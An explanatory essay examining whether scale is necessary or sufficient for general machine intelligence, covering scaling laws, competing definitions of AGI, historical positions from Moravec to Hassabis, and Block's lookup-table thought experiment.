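# Scale as Necessary or Sufficient for General Machine Intelligence

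## What is scaled, and what counts as general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly a person's breadth of ability, unlike a program that only plays chess. Most current attempts to build one use neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. These networks have kept improving as their makers enlarged them and trained them on more data, and the *scaling hypothesis* extrapolates from that record. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* distinguishes strong and weak forms of the idea, which it describes as the view that intelligence comes from simple units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a scale nobody has yet reached.

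Discussions of the hypothesis often conflate the claim that enough scale produces general intelligence (sufficiency) with the claim that no small system can have it (necessity). The meaning of each claim depends on what "scale" measures and what counts as general intelligence, and both terms have several possible definitions.

### How a language model learns and runs

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, start at random values. In each training step, the network takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The training program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times.

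The model's error is measured by its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero, while spreading probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give about 10.8. Nobody programs grammar or arithmetic into the network at this stage. It learns them, to whatever degree it does, because they lower the loss.

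After this, most developers train the model further on example answers and on problems with checkable solutions, to turn the text predictor into an assistant. The parameters then normally stay fixed. When a user supplies a prompt, the network outputs probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer text. A "reasoning" model generates lengthy working before its answer, and each token of it requires another run.

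### Four quantities under one name

"Scale" can refer to the number of parameters (N), to the amount of training data in tokens (D), to training compute (C), which is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, spent in training, or to inference compute, the operations spent each time someone uses the finished model. A simple approximation ties the first three together:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Passing the token through the network, called the forward pass, takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Generating a token requires only the forward pass, so it takes roughly 2N operations. The rule goes back to Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026)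 still relies on it.

The ratios between these quantities can vary by large factors from model to model. The table applies the rule to four models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives the parameter and token counts for OpenAI's GPT-3 and for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives those for Meta's Llama 3 8B.

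| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (6ND, in FLOP) | FLOP per generated token (2N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 350 billion |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 560 billion |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 140 billion |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 16 billion |

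Llama 3 8B has the fewest parameters of the models here, few enough to run on one consumer graphics card, but it used the most training compute. It has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, yet took more than twice the arithmetic to train because Meta trained it on fifty times as many tokens. So a task can be within a small model's ability and still take a lot of scale, if size is measured in parameters and scale in training compute.

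Meta did this to reduce running costs, since extra training is a one-time expense, while a smaller model is cheaper every time it is used. The practice is now common. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, collected 257 models whose developers had published both parameter and training-token counts. Among models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, excluding designs that activate only part of the network for each token, the median was 1,040 training tokens per parameter. Token counts need careful interpretation because developers often train on the same text several times, and models learn less from each repeat. In Huang and colleagues' fits for a 134-million-parameter model, four passes over the same text were worth between 3.0 and 3.9 passes over fresh text.

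Inference compute is another separate quantity, because a user can increase it after training has ended. Llama 3 8B can generate about 22 answers with the compute GPT-3 needs to generate one of the same length, and the smaller model may perform better if there is a way to identify a correct answer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that training a small model on extra tokens is worthwhile when users will sample from it repeatedly.

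However, more inference compute does not always go with a better result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports one model's results on unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. With the same parameters, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at the "low" reasoning setting and 62.7% at "max", while the total cost fell from about $38,000 at "low" to about $26,000 at "max". With reasoning switched off, the model scored 35.2%, which was also better than its score at "low".

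Two common techniques further complicate the measurement of scale. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a usually larger teacher model, so the student's parameter count and training compute do not include the teacher's. Retrieval lets a model fetch text or data from an outside store, such as an index of web pages, while it runs. Facts in the store need not take up parameters, though the store also has a size.

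### What the scaling law predicts

Loss falls so regularly as N and D grow that researchers can fit a curve to small training runs and use it to predict larger ones. The standard curve comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss after training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since most sentences could continue in more than one way. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from fitting the curve to measured runs. *Exploring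 Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) quotes the published values as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With those exponents, doubling the parameters reduces the first term by about 21%, and doubling the data reduces the second by about 18%.

For the models in the table, the formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3, 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.95 for Llama 3 8B. These values are only illustrative, because Meta used different text and split it into tokens differently, and because 1,875 tokens per parameter is far from the ratio used for Chinchilla. They still show how, in the formula, a great deal of data can make up for fewer parameters, since Llama 3 8B has almost the same predicted loss as Chinchilla, which is nearly nine times its size.

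More data can make up for fewer parameters only up to a point. The parameter penalty for a model with 8 billion parameters is about 0.17, and no amount of data reduces it, so on this curve the model's loss never falls below 1.86. A model of Chinchilla's size could in principle reach 1.77. If some ability required a loss of 1.80, the formula would rule out the smaller model, at least for this kind of network and training.

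It is unclear how far to trust the curve, because researchers have revised it before. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended raising both in about equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large the parameter adjustments are over time) for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they were. They tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, and Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks. A newer fit by Huang and colleagues changes the form of the curve. Adding the penalties for limited parameters and limited data left about three times the error of a version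 in which the larger penalty dominates, so that whichever of parameters and data is scarcer limits the result.

These curves predict L, a model's error on text. They don't predict intelligence, because the formula has no term for what a model can do. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, though enthusiastic about scale, grants that the curves leave open what real-world capability each further reduction in loss brings. Loss clearly carries some information about ability: Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7% above Gopher. But a larger improvement in one doesn't always mean a larger improvement in the other. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models from 30 million to 3 billion parameters and then gave them retrieval. The probability of the correct answer rose more in the smaller models, while accuracy on multiple-choice tests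 rose more in the larger ones. This can happen because a model can give the right answer a much higher probability than before and still rate a wrong answer as more likely.

Evidence that loss and ability agree is also sometimes weaker than it looks. Huang and colleagues report that results on 109 tasks match their loss results, but they score those tasks by how well the model predicts the correct continuation, which is also a measure of prediction error on text.

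### A working meaning of general intelligence

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. The field has no generally accepted test for AGI.

Whether a system counts as generally intelligent can depend on the definition chosen. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) checks the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held only under the family based purely on task performance. One author did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results are open to argument, but definitions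 that measure such different things seem very unlikely to have agreed.

In this report, general intelligence means competence across most of the cognitive tasks that ordinary adults do, including tasks that are new to the system. Without the requirement for new tasks, a system could qualify by being prepared for a known list. This definition is close to what Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, calls "minimal AGI", which The Decoder describes as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most humans typically perform. Legg reserves "full AGI" for systems that can handle the entire range of human cognitive tasks, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. The definition used here is vague, so some systems will be borderline cases.

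*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the University of California San Diego, uses a looser definition of general intelligence. It requires breadth across domains and depth within them, but not a humanlike design. Nor does it require perfection or mastery of everything, since no person has either. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, the paper sets out tiers of evidence, and the expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The paper concludes that frontier language models already meet it. If that is right, present methods have produced general intelligence at a scale companies have already paid for, so the sufficiency claim doesn't depend on a forecast. The necessity claim then becomes a question of how small an existing model can be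 and still pass the same tiers.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set a harder standard: the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities, taken from a theory that psychologists built on human test results, and give each a tenth of the total score, with 100% as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both are old models now, but the breakdown is still instructive, because both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Thirty points of progress had left that ability where it was, which is what one would expect if the method lacked something that more parameters and data do not supply. (It is not proof, as GPT-5 differed from GPT-4 in more than scale.)

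The same standard puts small models at a disadvantage. General knowledge is one of the ten abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues call reliance on outside search a "capability contortion", a strength that hides a weakness in memory. A small model that reasons well but looks up its facts would lose marks for doing so. To meet the standard, it would have to hold an educated adult's knowledge in its own memory, which sets some minimum size.

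In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view. They also list ten faculties, but they would evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, and compare it with people who have the same tools. They admit that this is odd, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Where the system's boundary is drawn matters a good deal in practice. On the games described above, GPT-6 Astra at "high" effort scored 54.8% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The working meaning also applies to whole systems, which is fair only if one states the sizes of the model and any outside store separately.

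A different objection is that competence is the wrong thing to measure. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system starts with and how much experience it has had. Unlimited training data can produce skill at a known task, so skill alone is no evidence of intelligence. On that view, competence that comes from ever more data shows little intelligence, which is a conceptual reason to doubt the sufficiency claim. GPT-6 Astra's results do not fully meet this objection. The model needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, but that comparison counts only experience inside the game and leaves out the text and practice that went into training. The working meaning of general intelligence does not require this kind of efficiency. A system that can handle most of what people do, including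 new tasks, counts as generally intelligent even if it needed far more text than any person could read.

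## The two claims and how they differ

The sufficiency claim is that a stated method produces general intelligence once it has enough scale. The necessity claim is that no system below a stated scale can be generally intelligent, at least within a stated class of methods. Sufficiency concerns systems above some size, while necessity concerns systems below one, so evidence about large systems may reveal little about small ones. People can easily confuse the two claims because the record of larger models doing better seems to support both.

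### The claims in full

Let s(x) stand for how much of some resource a system x has or used, such as its parameters or its training compute. The claims are then:

- Sufficiency: for a method M, there is an amount T such that every system M produces with s(x) ≥ T is generally intelligent.
- Necessity: for a class of methods C and an amount t, every generally intelligent system that a method in C produces has s(x) ≥ t.

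M is a single recipe consisting of a network design, a kind of data and a training objective. C can be as narrow as "networks that learn by predicting text" or as wide as "all possible programs", and a wider class makes the claim bolder. The choice of resource matters just as much. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took more training compute. If Llama 3 8B did something that supposedly required GPT-3's scale, that would refute the claim about parameters but not a claim about training compute.

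A minimum number of parameters is meaningful only if each parameter has limited precision, as it does in real networks. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) point out in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that the formula sin(ωx), which has one adjustable number, ω, is infinitely complex by a standard measure. With enough digits in ω, the curve can sort any number of well-chosen points into two groups in any way.

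One can sensibly believe that scaling will succeed without knowing how much is needed, so a sufficiency claim can leave its threshold, T, unspecified, though this makes the claim very hard to refute. A necessity claim without a number adds almost nothing to what is already accepted, since hardly anyone doubts that general intelligence takes a program of more than trivial size.

Either claim can also be trivially true. No noughts-and-crosses program of any size is generally intelligent, so for that class of programs the necessity claim holds at every t. The sufficiency claim is trivially true if T is larger than anything that could exist. The versions worth arguing about assume that generally intelligent systems of the relevant kind are possible.

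Neither claim implies the other. Let m be the smallest number of parameters with which any system in C is generally intelligent. If some method in C works at T parameters, then m is at most T. A necessity claim with threshold t implies that m is at least t. If 10 trillion parameters are enough, 8 billion may be enough too. And if nothing under 1 billion works, larger networks could still fail because the method lacks something other than size. Someone who holds both claims about the same resource has to accept that t is no greater than T, but T could be thousands of times larger, and much of the practical argument about small models concerns sizes between the two.

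In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) compared the problem to flight. He wrote that even a shingle will fly with enough power, whereas Langley's steam-powered aircraft and the human-powered aircraft of the 1970s showed how hard flight is without it. In August 1977, however, the pedal-powered Gossamer Condor won a prize for flying a figure-of-eight course. A powerful engine is therefore sufficient for flight but not necessary.

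### In principle and in practice

"No small system can be generally intelligent" might mean that such a system is impossible, or only that people cannot find one with the resources they have. The sufficiency claim can likewise be about what is possible in principle or about what people can build. A table listing a suitable reply to every possible conversation would behave intelligently, but nobody could build one, so it supports sufficiency only in principle.

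Moravec argued for scale on practical grounds. He presumed that physics allows things functionally equivalent to human beings but "vastly smaller and more efficient". They are hard to find, though, because the number of designs to examine grows exponentially with the number of parts. Two options for each of 40 parts give about a trillion combinations. A designer who settles the parts in four stages of ten has only 4 × 1,024, or 4,096, combinations to examine, but will probably end up with a design that uses more parts than the best one. Moravec held that evolution and engineers both work in stages, so the size of a brain partly reflects how evolution searched and need not be the smallest that would work.

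*The Scaling Hypothesis* contains a similar split. Gwern asks why anyone needs to train large models when small ones "provably exist" with the same performance, and notes that distillation can shrink a model to as little as a hundredth of its size. But he also calls attempts to create small models without first training big ones increasingly futile. He seems to think that a capable model needn't be large, but that in practice people need large models to create it. However, a smaller network that matches a given large one may still be far from tiny.

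Showing that scale is necessary in principle, for every possible method, would take a mathematical proof. Shane Legg has proved something like this for prediction. He showed that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex.

### Four positions and who has held them

Moravec came close to holding both claims in 1976. He was concerned with processing speed, which corresponds to inference compute per second. He estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 simple operations per second, such as edge detection, on million-pixel images. A PDP-10, a research computer of the time, took about 160 seconds to perform one, so it was 1.6 million times slower. Moravec called processing power an essential ingredient missing from AI research, and in a 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he complained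 that the field had centred on computers "less powerful than absolutely necessary". His sufficiency claim was looser. He expected fast machines to let researchers try schemes that were then impractical and improve them step by step, so power would help people find the right program as well as run it.

John McCarthy, a founder of AI, doubted both claims in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and he thought existing computers could achieve it if people programmed them well enough. He conceded that the shortest path might include Moravec's million-fold increase. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he still thought the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

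McCarthy also had a test of sufficiency, based on the fact that a slow computer running a correct program still gives the right answer, only late. On Moravec's figures, fully processing one picture took about 1,000 operations of 160 seconds each, or roughly 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he should have been able to demonstrate a brute-force solution to vision if one was known. The test works well for a program that someone has already written, but badly for one that has to learn. At the PDP-10's speed of about a million instructions per second, training GPT-3 would have taken about ten billion years.

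Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, thinks scale is necessary and probably not sufficient. He told Alex Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that he was sure AGI would need large foundation models (general-purpose networks, such as language models) as a key component. He was less sure whether they would be the only component, but if pushed he would guess that one or two big innovations were also needed. By AGI he meant a system with every human cognitive capability, including the ability to come up with something like general relativity. Someone with a less demanding definition could call scale sufficient without contradicting him.

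| Sufficient? | Necessary? | Holder | What is scaled, and in what sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Moravec, 1976 | Processing speed; both claims in practice |
| Yes | No | Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, 2020 | Parameters, data and training compute; a finished model need not be large in principle |
| Probably not | Yes | Hassabis, speaking to Kantrowitz, 2026 | Foundation models, with no minimum size given |
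| Doubtful | No | McCarthy, 1976 and 2007 | Processing speed; not necessary in principle |

### Gwern's strong and weak hypotheses

The strong scaling hypothesis, as Gwern put it in 2020, is that scale is sufficient for general intelligence once researchers have found a scalable architecture. His examples of such architectures are self-attention, which lets a network relate each token in a text to the others, and convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image. According to the hypothesis, researchers can then simply train ever larger networks, and ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data.

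Becoming "ever more sophisticated" doesn't amount to reaching general intelligence, since a quantity can rise forever and stay below a given level. Gwern offers a rough threshold in a footnote. If GPT-3 had about twice a person's error in predicting text, and the scaling curve continued, then matching human prediction would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's training compute, or around 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. He calls the extrapolation irresponsible, and it also assumes that predicting text as well as a person requires a person's understanding. Still, it gives the claim a threshold T that someone could in principle test.

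The weak hypothesis, which Gwern ascribed to DeepMind, is that AGI requires finding the right algorithms and in effect replicating a mammalian brain module by module. The modules would be very large and expensive, and researchers would have to invent and tune each one. On this view, scale is necessary but not sufficient. The names are a little misleading, because the weak hypothesis is not a milder version of the strong one. Anyone who accepts the strong hypothesis has to reject the claim that AGI must be invented piece by piece.

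Views within DeepMind have differed. Verdict reports that Nando de Freitas, one of its scientists, declared "It’s all about scale now!" and argued that larger models, larger datasets and more computing power could achieve AGI by themselves. Hassabis's position in 2026 is closer to the weak hypothesis, but it adds only one or two breakthroughs to a foundation model, far fewer than the number of modules in a whole brain.

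Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, states the conditions for sufficiency more fully than most. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he stood by his 2017 hypothesis that progress depends mostly on about seven things and little on clever techniques. Compute, the quantity of data and the length of training are matters of scale. The others are broad, good-quality data, an objective that keeps working as the system grows, and two factors that keep the arithmetic of training stable. By Amodei's account, early models trained on narrow collections of text, such as fiction, generalised poorly, and generalisation came with GPT-2's wide sample of the web. Training on more of the same narrow text might not have produced it.

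Other writers use "strong" and "weak" differently. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin apply the terms to two hypotheses about what happens as training compute rises, neither of which is a claim that scale is necessary. The weak hypothesis is that a model's error falls along a power law, and the strong one is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly.

### What would refute each claim

One generally intelligent system below t would refute a necessity claim, as long as it belongs to the class in question and its scale is measured in the resource the claim is about. A general model with 4 billion parameters would refute "general intelligence takes at least 10 billion parameters" even if its makers had distilled it from a far larger teacher. It would not refute a claim about the total compute needed to produce it, including the compute used to train the teacher. It also would not refute a claim about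 the size of the whole system if it relied on an enormous external data store.

A small system that does one task well can refute only claims about the scale needed for that task. McCarthy noted that by 2007 a machine costing a few hundred dollars could play master-level chess. This showed that chess at that level does not need a supercomputer, but not whether general intelligence does. The required scale may also differ between abilities. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec accepted that existing hardware might plausibly be sufficient for reasoning, but called the same idea "preposterous for sensing" because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second.

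Estimates that AGI could run on modest hardware don't refute the claim that scale is necessary, however confident they are, because they are guesses about programs nobody has written. *Is it possible to prevent AGI* cites Steve Byrnes's estimate that AGI could probably run on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, with 16 GiB of memory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's that a home computer from 1995 would be enough. The two machines differ in speed by something like a factor of a million, which suggests that the estimates are based on little evidence.

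The sufficiency claim is harder to refute, because a model that fails at one scale may succeed at a larger one. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, was poor at learning a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, could do it. A model can even improve steadily while its score stays near zero. If it has a 60% chance of getting each digit of a five-digit sum right, independently of the others, it gets the whole sum right about 8% of the time. At 95% per digit, this rises to about 77%. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe work by Schaeffer and colleagues in which gains in arithmetic no longer looked sudden once the researchers gave credit for partly correct answers.

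If T is not specified, no finite number of failures can strictly disprove sufficiency. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin make a similar complaint about their strong hypothesis, which they consider unfalsifiable because it does not predict which abilities will appear or when. The power law for error is falsifiable, since the curve might flatten, but they find it uninteresting without a link to ability. That seems a bit harsh, because a flattening curve would remove much of the reason to expect further gains from the same method. A plateau in ability across several large increases in scale would be more direct evidence against sufficiency, especially if a change of method then ended the plateau.

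Gwern's list of ways scaling might have failed includes different kinds of failure. Training might have required more text than exists, or models might have had to grow by "100 orders of magnitude". In either case, scale could be sufficient in principle but useless in practice. Or the architecture might have been unable to handle abstraction and stopped improving however large it grew, which would make the sufficiency claim false for that method.

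### Small compared with what?

GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, was a large model in 2019. GPT-3 was 117 times larger a year later, and today 1.5 billion parameters is small even for a model meant to run on a laptop. A threshold defined relative to other models therefore changes over time, while an absolute one, such as "at least 10 billion parameters", does not.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, that covered most models under 10 billion parameters. This relative definition is sensible for asking who can run a model, but awkward in a claim that scale is necessary for general intelligence. If consumer devices gain memory, larger models will count as small, so "no small model is generally intelligent" can become false without any change in what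 a 10-billion-parameter model can do.

Defining small by comparison with the largest models causes a worse problem. Suppose only the very largest models are generally intelligent today, and companies later build models a hundred times larger. Today's general models will then be a hundredth the size of the largest, with no loss of ability. So if the largest models keep growing, the claim "no model a hundredth the size of the largest is general" eventually becomes false, even if the minimum size needed for general intelligence never falls.

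Moravec (1998) tried to set an absolute threshold in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* by estimating the processing power and memory needed to match the brain's general intellectual performance. Such an estimate doesn't go out of date when computers improve, though a better method could show it was too high. GPT-2 illustrates the risk of inferring a minimum from a single failure. Gwern suggested that it was too small or too shallow to learn from examples in its prompt, but added that it might just not have trained for long enough on enough data. If training was the problem, GPT-2's size of 1.5 billion parameters was not what prevented it from learning this way.

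### "Small can be general" and "larger is better"

A system can be generally intelligent even if a larger one would be better, though people often argue as if these ideas were incompatible. An ordinary adult counts as generally intelligent under the working definition, even though a leading physicist is much better at physics. General intelligence is a threshold, while "larger is better" is a claim about how systems compare, including those above the threshold.

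In *Three Observations*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gives a simple version of the ranking claim, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Under this rule, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so more resources always help, and intelligence doesn't begin at any particular size. Whether a model built with few resources counts as generally intelligent depends on where the threshold is set. The resources are mainly training compute, data and inference compute, so a model with more parameters isn't necessarily more intelligent.

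Larger models do not always do better. Gopher did worse than the much smaller Chinchilla because its makers trained it on too little data for its size. The defensible claim is that a larger model does better than a smaller one when both use the same method and have enough data.

Conversely, showing that small models are good enough for a job doesn't show that larger ones are no better. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) claims that small models have decisively challenged "bigger is better" because they match or beat large ones at many tasks, such as calling software tools and producing structured output. But it recommends keeping a large model in reserve for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgement and pulling together very long documents. That is a good argument against paying for a large model on every request. It gives no reason to think the small model is general,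 since the tasks reserved for the large model include much of what a test of generality would cover.

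## Lookup tables and exhaustive search: sufficiency in principle

It is fairly easy to show that scale can produce intelligent behaviour if resources are unlimited. A machine could store a suitable reply to everything anyone might say, or search through every possible explanation of what it has observed. Both ideas arose outside arguments about scale. Philosophers know the stored replies as an objection to the Turing test, and the search comes from the mathematical theory of prediction.

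### Block's machine

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that could pass an hour-long test by looking up its replies.

The makers of Block's machine start with every sequence of sentences that people could type in an hour, a finite number because typing speed is limited. They keep the sequences that read as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly to the judge. A nonsensical reply counts as sensible if the judge asked for nonsense. To keep the replies consistent, they model them on one particular person, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha. Then they record these conversations on tape.

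During the test, the judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues until the hour is over, and the machine only ever matches text and copies out the next sentence.

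Block also gives a smaller version, in which the conversations form a tree. The tree branches for each thing the judge might say but holds only one reply to each. He thought the same method could control a whole robot. For instance, eyes that work like a film camera can deliver only a finite number of picture sequences in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to every one.

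### What Block wanted to show

Block was arguing against a behavioural account of intelligence, on which being intelligent is simply having the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He chose the word "capacity" because a paralysed person, or someone pretending to be stupid, may never give a sensible answer and still be intelligent. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, as opposed to being cleverer than other people. His argument runs:

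1. If the behavioural account is right, anything with the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says is intelligent.
2. The machine has that capacity, at least for an hour.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. So the behavioural account is wrong, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. Block writes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but only copies each one's moves onto the other's board. Block also holds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced the tape, because its processing is so elementary.

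Step 2 might seem to depend on the time limit, because the machine can't respond once its stored conversations run out. Block replies that people have limits too, and that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years.

Step 2 matters more than step 3 for the question of scale. It amounts to the claim that enough storage with the right contents produces intelligent conversation through a process with nothing clever in it.

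### How large the table would be

An hour of conversation at about 167 words a minute, with five characters to a word, comes to 50,000 characters. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, which means that each extra character doubles the number of plausible texts on average. (A keyboard offers far more than two options, but most letters are easy to guess from the ones before.) The number of plausible hour-long conversations is then about

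2^50,000 ≈ 10^15,000

The tree needs only one reply to each thing the judge might say, so the number of entries depends only on the judge's half of the text. If the judge types 25,000 characters, the table needs about 2^25,000, or 10^7,500, entries. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so even if each atom could hold a whole entry, the table would fill about 10^7,420 universes. A two-hour test would square the number of entries, to about 10^15,000.

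The estimate is rough. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character from Claude Shannon, who had people guess the next letter of a text. Those values give tables of about 10^4,500 and 10^9,800 entries. They cover only fairly ordinary text, and a complete table would also need replies to strange questions. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) allows for some of these by letting the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly common words with a few invented ones, which gives more than 10^367 possible messages. McDermott estimates that the tree has 10^17,500 points after about fifty exchanges, though his figures multiply out to nearer 10^18,400. Block's own estimate, which he called utterly arbitrary, was 10^1,500 conversations. These estimates differ by thousands of orders of magnitude, but a table of any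 of these sizes would be impossible to build.

Block did not see this as a problem, because his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. A claim about what intelligence is fails if even one counterexample is possible, however outlandish. He added that the tapes might fit inside a human head if matter were infinitely divisible.

*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) argues that physics limits the information in a region of space, however finely matter divides. Shieber calculated how long a memorising machine could keep up a conversation if its storage filled the universe. With a generous allowance of 10^200 bits, it would run out after about 670 characters, or less than a minute of talk. The size of the universe hardly affects the result, because the table doubles with every bit of conversation. Even with 10^1,200 bits, the machine would last about 800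 words, which is under five minutes.

Shieber (2014) later calculated in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* that a store the size of the universe would last for 37 seconds of a Turing test, or 27 seconds after allowing for the time signals take to cross it. A store one mile in radius, holding a terabit in each cubic centimetre, would last for 5.6 seconds.

Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle, but argues that a judge can still get overwhelming evidence against memorisation by sampling conversations. Suppose a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations. The chance that it handles more than three-quarters of a random sample is at most about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations, and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. So a machine that does well on a large sample almost certainly has a general ability, and no store in this universe could supply that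 ability by memorising. Real judges don't choose their questions at random, but the argument does explain why nobody who met a fluent machine would seriously suspect that it was Block's. It doesn't follow that the machine is intelligent, and Shieber claims only to have answered this objection.

### A table of sums and a rule for adding

The table's size comes far more from the method than from the task, as arithmetic shows. A table of the sums of any two numbers of up to ten digits needs 10^10 × 10^10, or 10^20, entries. At about four bytes per answer, it would fill some 20 million 20-terabyte hard drives. The method taught in school gives the same answers using the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying. Moving to eleven-digit numbers makes the table a hundred times larger but adds only one column to the school method.

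A lookup table can be as small as a rule that gives the same answers. *The Scaling Hypothesis* guesses that a neural network could memorise tens of thousands of additions in the space that a general procedure for adding takes up. The procedure takes less space when there are many more cases than that. This difference in size affects what language models learn in training.

Computer scientists classify methods by how the time or memory they need grows with the size n of the problem. They usually call a method efficient if this grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2^n. Block's table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses the distinction between efficient and inefficient methods to narrow down what a sceptic about AI can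 sensibly claim. Because the table is finite, a program that passes the Turing test exists in the mathematical sense. Anyone who thinks no computer could pass must therefore argue about resources, for example by claiming that every program able to pass needs exponentially growing time, memory or program length, so that the table is about the best anyone can do.

Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for that claim and little hope of proving it, since in 2011 mathematicians could not even prove P ≠ NP. That much better-defined conjecture is that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. People hold conversations using about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses. If a brain is roughly an efficient computer, which Aaronson does not claim to show, then a compact method for conversation exists, as one does for addition.

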